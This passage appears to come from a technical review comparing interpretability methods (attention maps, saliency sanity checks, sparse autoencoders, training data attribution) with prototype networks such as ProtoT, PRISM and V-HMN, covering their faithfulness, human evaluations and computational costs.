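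It therefore makes little sense to ask which display is most interpretable without naming a task that all of them could help with, such as judging whether the network is right. People who argue for prototypes often don't name a task and start instead from the known weaknesses of attention and saliency maps, which prototypes could share.

### The dispute over attention weights

The best-known case against attention maps is *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace. They worked mainly with recurrent networks that process a text one word at a time and then combine the results in a single attention layer. They compared each word's attention weight with two estimates of its importance: the gradient, and the change in the output when they removed the word. The agreement was usually weak.

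They then kept each trained network fixed and searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but left the output almost unchanged. They usually found some. *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) cites both results as reasons to doubt that attention maps are faithful.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network computes its attention weights with the same parameters it uses for everything else, so it may be unable to produce weights that somebody picks separately for each text. They also argued that an explanation can be good without being the only one.

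Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments gave some support to both sides. On some tasks, networks with equal weights on every word did about as well as those with learned attention, so the learned weights can't have mattered much. They also trained whole networks to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. A simpler model that looked at each word separately did worse when guided by these networks' weights than by the original ones, so the original weights evidently carried some information about which words mattered.

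The dispute was never settled, and researchers have largely moved on to other methods. In 2026, Yordanov and colleagues still cited Jain and Wallace for the point that a large attention weight does not necessarily indicate causal importance. They described interventions as the common way to find out which parts of a language model matter, and sparse autoencoders as a promising way to separate its features. The 2019 experiments used much simpler networks than today's transformers, which have attention in every layer and skip connections around it. An attention map from one layer of a transformer is probably less informative about the decision than a map from a recurrent network's only attention layer.

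Jain and Wallace's complaint applies directly to V-HMN's retrieval weights, because many other weightings of the slots would give the same retrieved vector. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to it is also strong here. V-HMN computes all 2,500 weights of a local read from the direction of one query vector. Because only the direction matters, a query of 256 numbers has 255 free coordinates, while matching a given retrieved vector means satisfying 256 equations. Usually, then, no other query retrieves the same vector, and the memory could not produce the alternative weightings.

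That makes the weights a more meaningful record of the read than the number of alternatives suggests, but it doesn't make them a measure of importance. Testing whether they measure importance would require removing slots one at a time and checking whether the heavily weighted ones affect the decision most. The V-HMN experiments switched off or scrambled whole reads rather than individual slots. Yordanov and colleagues disabled single prototypes, with mixed results. In PRISM, each active prototype's contribution to the next word's score can be calculated exactly, so no removal test is needed at that last step.

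### Randomising the network behind the map

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo, who later helped to design PRISM, and his colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working backwards, and observed how the maps changed. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These labels have nothing to do with the pictures, so a network has to memorise its training examples.

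Plain gradients passed these tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature grid of a late convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines of objects, failed because its maps looked much the same when most of the network's weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that such maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. People had found the maps convincing because they outlined the object, but the outlines did not depend on what the network had learned.

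Later work has made the randomisation test look less decisive. Alexander Binder, Leander Weber and colleagues showed in 2023 that maps of uninformative noise can score very well on it, because noise changes completely each time. They also found that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the pattern of strong and weak activations in place, so even a faithful map should not change entirely. Failing the test still counts against a method, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

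The idea has since spread to language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random parameters. The features got automatic interpretability scores similar to those for trained transformers.

This matters for prototypes because much of the evidence that they are readable comes from the same kind of scoring. The published tests of V-HMN, ProtoT and PRISM do not include a randomised network. The closest test is García-Cuesta and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, in which random, frozen prototypes still decoded into sharp pictures. This resembles guided backpropagation's failure, although the encoder and decoder in the digit experiment had been free to adapt.

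ProtoT's comparison with random sentences also does not show how much of its result comes from training. In the first layer of a language model, a given word has much the same vector wherever it appears. A random prototype would be closer to some words than to others, and the sequences that activated it most would tend to contain those words. The scoring instructions for GPT-5.1 count a recurring word or punctuation mark as a theme. An untrained ProtoT might therefore score well above the random sentences, at least in its early layers. Scoring an untrained ProtoT would be an easy way to measure the contribution of training.

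### Heat maps and prototypes in front of people

The closest thing to a direct comparison is HIVE, an evaluation that Sunnie Kim, Nicole Meister and colleagues published in 2022. They recruited nearly 1,000 people through Mechanical Turk and tested two methods that produce heat maps, Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two that produce prototypes, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet is a network that scores small image patches separately and adds up the results.

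In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct class. Kim and colleagues left out the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than on what they knew about birds.

With both kinds of display, participants tended to believe the network's answer even when it was wrong. The explanations for right and wrong answers were too similar for people to tell apart reliably. Kim and colleagues also found that people's judgements of similarity differed from those of the prototype networks, which fits the low acceptance of matches that Davoodi and colleagues reported a year later.

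HIVE is therefore evidence against the idea that prototypes protect people from overtrust where heat maps do not. It is less useful for ranking the methods, because the tasks had to differ somewhat to suit each display, and a set of prototypes takes much longer to study than one heat map. The networks are also old. But the result should worry designers, because one of their main hopes for explanations is that they will help people catch a network's mistakes.

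ProtoPNet's good result for predicting decisions doesn't contradict this, because people can follow how evidence adds up to a decision without being able to judge whether the evidence is good.

### Highlighting words with the help of prototypes

A model can also combine prototypes with saliency. Fanconi and colleagues built a text classifier whose prototypes are training sentences, and added a display of the words responsible for each match. The method repeatedly removes the word whose removal lowers the similarity most. It then highlights the smallest set of removed words that accounts for at least 75% of the similarity lost after ten removals. For one negative film review, the closest prototype was a sentence beginning "Plodding, poorly written", and the display marked the important words in both.

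They compared their highlights with those of an earlier network that selects a few words from the text and classifies the text from them. The comparison used two standard measures. If $x$ is the text, $r$ the highlighted words and $c$ the predicted class, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the network's confidence in its answer when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, so a low score means they are enough to maintain most of the confidence. The figures below are for short film reviews and are in percentage points.

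| | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prototype network | 52.90 | 2.63 | 82.65% |
| Word-selecting network | 19.12 | 5.81 | 73.84% |

The prototype network did better on both measures, and by a wide margin on comprehensiveness. But neither measure adjusts for how many words a method highlights, and highlighting more words makes it easier to improve both scores. Fanconi and colleagues' method can highlight up to ten words for each of three prototypes, which could be most of a one-sentence review. It also chooses words by removing them, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

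The highlights, which Fanconi and colleagues describe as post-hoc, are a saliency method applied to the similarity instead of the final answer. So the result suggests that the two kinds of explanation are useful together, but it provides little evidence about which is better. A comparison with an attention map or an ordinary saliency map of the same prototype network would have been more informative.

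### ProtoT's channels against a standard transformer

Yordanov and colleagues compared ProtoT's prototypes with parts of a LLaMA-style transformer of the same size, trained on the same text. GPT-5.1 scored each part by the method described earlier. One comparison used the transformer's attention heads, which each compute their own attention weights. The others used features from sparse autoencoders that the researchers trained on each layer of the transformer. They chose 32 of the 4,096 features per layer, either by how much their activation varied or by how often they were active.

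| | Disentanglement (1–10) | Coverage of main theme (1–10) | Number of themes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtoT prototypes | 6.52 | 7.88 | 3.86 |
| Autoencoder features, highest variance | 5.91 | 7.86 | 4.33 |
| Autoencoder features, most frequent | 5.52 | 7.47 | 4.68 |
| Attention heads | 5.02 | 6.69 | 5.02 |
| Random sentences | 3.20 | 4.03 | 6.97 |

ProtoT has a clear advantage over the attention heads, but heads and prototypes are not really comparable units. The transformer has four heads in each of its 12 layers, 48 in all, while ProtoT has 384 prototypes. Each head therefore has about eight times as much to cover, so we'd expect it to mix more themes whatever the architecture. A fairer comparison would use ProtoT with four prototypes per layer, or a transformer with 32 heads per layer.

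The scoring also overlooks the purpose of attention, which is to move information between words. A head that always attends to the previous word would get a low score because it has no theme, even though a person could explain its function in one sentence.

The autoencoder comparison is better because both sides have 384 units. The difference in disentanglement is 0.61, about a third of the spread between individual prototypes. With this many units, that is too large to be sampling error. The difference in coverage is practically zero.

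Yordanov and colleagues say that their selection deliberately favoured the autoencoder, since they picked its most informative features but scored every prototype. I doubt it did, because a feature that is active very often, or whose activation varies a lot, is likely to respond to several common things. The most frequently active features did score worse. The 32 chosen features are less than 1% of those in each layer, and the rarer ones may well be more specific. A random sample would have shown whether they are.

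The same instructions labelled every item a "prototype", whichever network it came from, so the label probably made little difference. It matters more that a single language model supplied every score and that no human rescored a sample.

The paper also compares how concentrated the activations are. In ProtoT, the routing becomes more selective in later layers, with fewer channels taking more of the weight, while the transformer's heads show no steady trend. Concentrated routing is easier to display because the top few channels account for more of what a layer reads and writes, but a concentrated weighting can be just as hard to name as a diffuse one.

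### Whether outside tools can read PRISM more easily

Ley and colleagues tested how well a sparse autoencoder could describe PRISM. They replaced the final representation in each of three small models with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the predictions became. Cross-entropy rose by 0.470 in an ordinary transformer, 0.332 in PRISM without clustering and 0.262 in standard PRISM.

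Most of the gain came from sparse reconstruction, and clustering added a little more. This is fairly unsurprising, since PRISM's training already pushes its representations to be sums of a few vectors. The result is useful because a designer who adopts prototypes can keep the other tools and may find that they work better. It also weakens the usual contrast between explanations built into a network and explanations produced afterwards.

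### Tracing an answer to its training data

Gradients can score training examples as well as pixels. This is called training data attribution, and it is the closest rival to prototypes in one respect, because both connect an output with earlier cases. The usual method estimates the influence of a training example by

$$g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}.$$

Here $g_{\text{train}}$ is the gradient of the error on the training example, $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the error on the output in question, and the Hessian $H$ corrects for the curvature of the loss. Inverting $H$ exactly is infeasible for a language model because it has too many parameters. EK-FAC, the baseline in Ley and colleagues' tests, is a standard approximation.

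PRISM makes the calculation smaller by considering only the prototype vectors. If the set of active prototypes stays fixed, a training position affects only the prototypes that were active there. For a training position $s$ and a query $q$, the score is then

$$S(s \to q) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}_s} \big\langle [u_q]_i,\; \nabla_{p_i} L_s \big\rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{K}_s$ is the set of prototypes active at $s$, $L_s$ is the error there, and $u_q$ is the query's gradient after the curvature correction. The sum has one term for each active prototype. The system can store what it needs for those terms in advance, so that answering a query requires no further passes through the model.

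Ley and colleagues round the 470-fold speed-up mentioned earlier to about 500. They measured it on the small children's-stories model, running both methods on the same graphics processor. Restricting the calculation to prototypes made it only about twice as fast. The remaining factor of about 235 came from storing the training records beforehand. Building that store also takes time, which matters for a single question but becomes negligible over thousands.

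Gradient methods can also store their results, but a full gradient for every training example would take an enormous amount of space. Researchers usually compress the gradients with a random projection. When Ley and colleagues gave compressed EK-FAC gradients the same storage as PRISM's records, the gradients recovered fewer of the highly ranked training sequences than PRISM did. This is the most convincing part of the comparison because both methods had the same amount of storage.

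The evidence on quality is more limited, coming from five queries with four to eight target words each. The stored version kept about 80% of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation had placed in its top 5%, while a random choice would keep 5%. This shows that storing the records loses little, but not that the original ranking was right. The top 5% of a large training set also contains far more sequences than the perhaps ten a person would look at.

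PRISM's rankings overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, and the overlap was greater with the curvature correction. Ley and colleagues call EK-FAC, which is itself an approximation, a reference and not the truth. The decisive test, which they leave to future work, would be to remove the highly ranked examples, retrain, and see whether the output changes more than after removing random ones. For now, PRISM produces rankings similar to EK-FAC's much faster, but it is unknown how often either method's rankings are correct.

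### What a prototype network costs

Attention maps and gradients have a large practical advantage over prototypes because they work on models that already exist. Ley and colleagues found that well-grounded prototypes require training a network with them in place, so a designer has to accept any loss of performance from the new architecture. The table compares each network with a conventional one from the same tests. PRISM's task score is its average accuracy on seven standard tests.

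| Network | Quality, prototypes | Quality, conventional | Speed, prototypes | Speed, conventional |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtoT, larger version | perplexity 29.5 | 25.8 | not given | not given |
| ProtoT, small version | perplexity about 90 | 78.7 | 25.2 batches/s | 55.1 batches/s |
| PRISM 1.6B, FineWeb-Edu text | task score 48.95% | 48.89% | 40,400 tokens/s | 41,500 tokens/s |
| PRISM 1.6B, Nemotron text | task score 47.32% | 49.67% | not given | not given |
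| V-HMN, filled memory, CIFAR-10 | accuracy 93.56% | 91.66% | 8,874 images/s | 29,360 images/s |

ProtoT loses the most in quality. Its perplexity is about 14% higher than that of the LLaMA-style transformer, and it averages 67.6 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with the transformer's 71.6. The gap also widens with longer texts. With 2,048 tokens of context, the small ProtoT has a perplexity of 83.0, slightly worse than with 1,024, while the transformer reaches 61.9. Yordanov and colleagues attribute this to the bottleneck of passing everything through 32 channels, and found that wider vectors helped more than extra prototypes.

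They also report that ProtoT beats the transformer at generating text, with an Elo rating of 1,021 against 975. That difference means winning about 57% of comparisons. The judge was a small language model that compared continuations of 100 prompts, so this is weak evidence against the perplexity figures. In one published sample, ProtoT generates three consecutive statements that the risk of prostate cancer is higher in men than in women.

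ProtoT trains at less than half the transformer's speed, but its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It overtakes the transformer at about 32,000 tokens and is around three times as fast at 131,000. The value of this speedup depends on how well a larger ProtoT predicts text at such lengths, which the perplexity tests did not cover.

PRISM adds much less overhead. At 1.6 billion parameters, its prototypes increase the parameter count by 1.7% and slow training by less than 3%. In the models trained on 10 billion tokens, its task scores range from 2.35 points below to 0.06 points above those of the matching transformers. The claim that it stays within 2.5 points is based on these results.

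PRISM does worse on perplexity, which is between 5% and 16% higher than in the matching transformers. On the Nemotron text, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach a task score of 49.75%, which the transformer had nearly matched after 10 billion. Five times as much training would be expensive for a company that trains large models, although the best FineWeb-Edu result suggests that better settings can reduce the extra training needed.

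In its designers' tests, V-HMN is more accurate than the vision transformer, but it processes fewer than a third as many CIFAR-10 images per second and needs nearly three times as much graphics memory. On CIFAR-100, it processes 10,692 images per second, compared with the transformer's 29,114.

According to *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition*, reading the memory takes 20.4% of V-HMN's running time on CIFAR-10 and 7.6% on CIFAR-100, while collecting each token's neighbourhood takes longer. Even if the reads took no time, V-HMN would process only about 11,100 CIFAR-10 images per second. A filled memory adds no measurable accuracy under strong augmentation, so a designer who uses that recipe could remove the reads and save about a fifth of the running time on CIFAR-10, losing only the display of prototypes.
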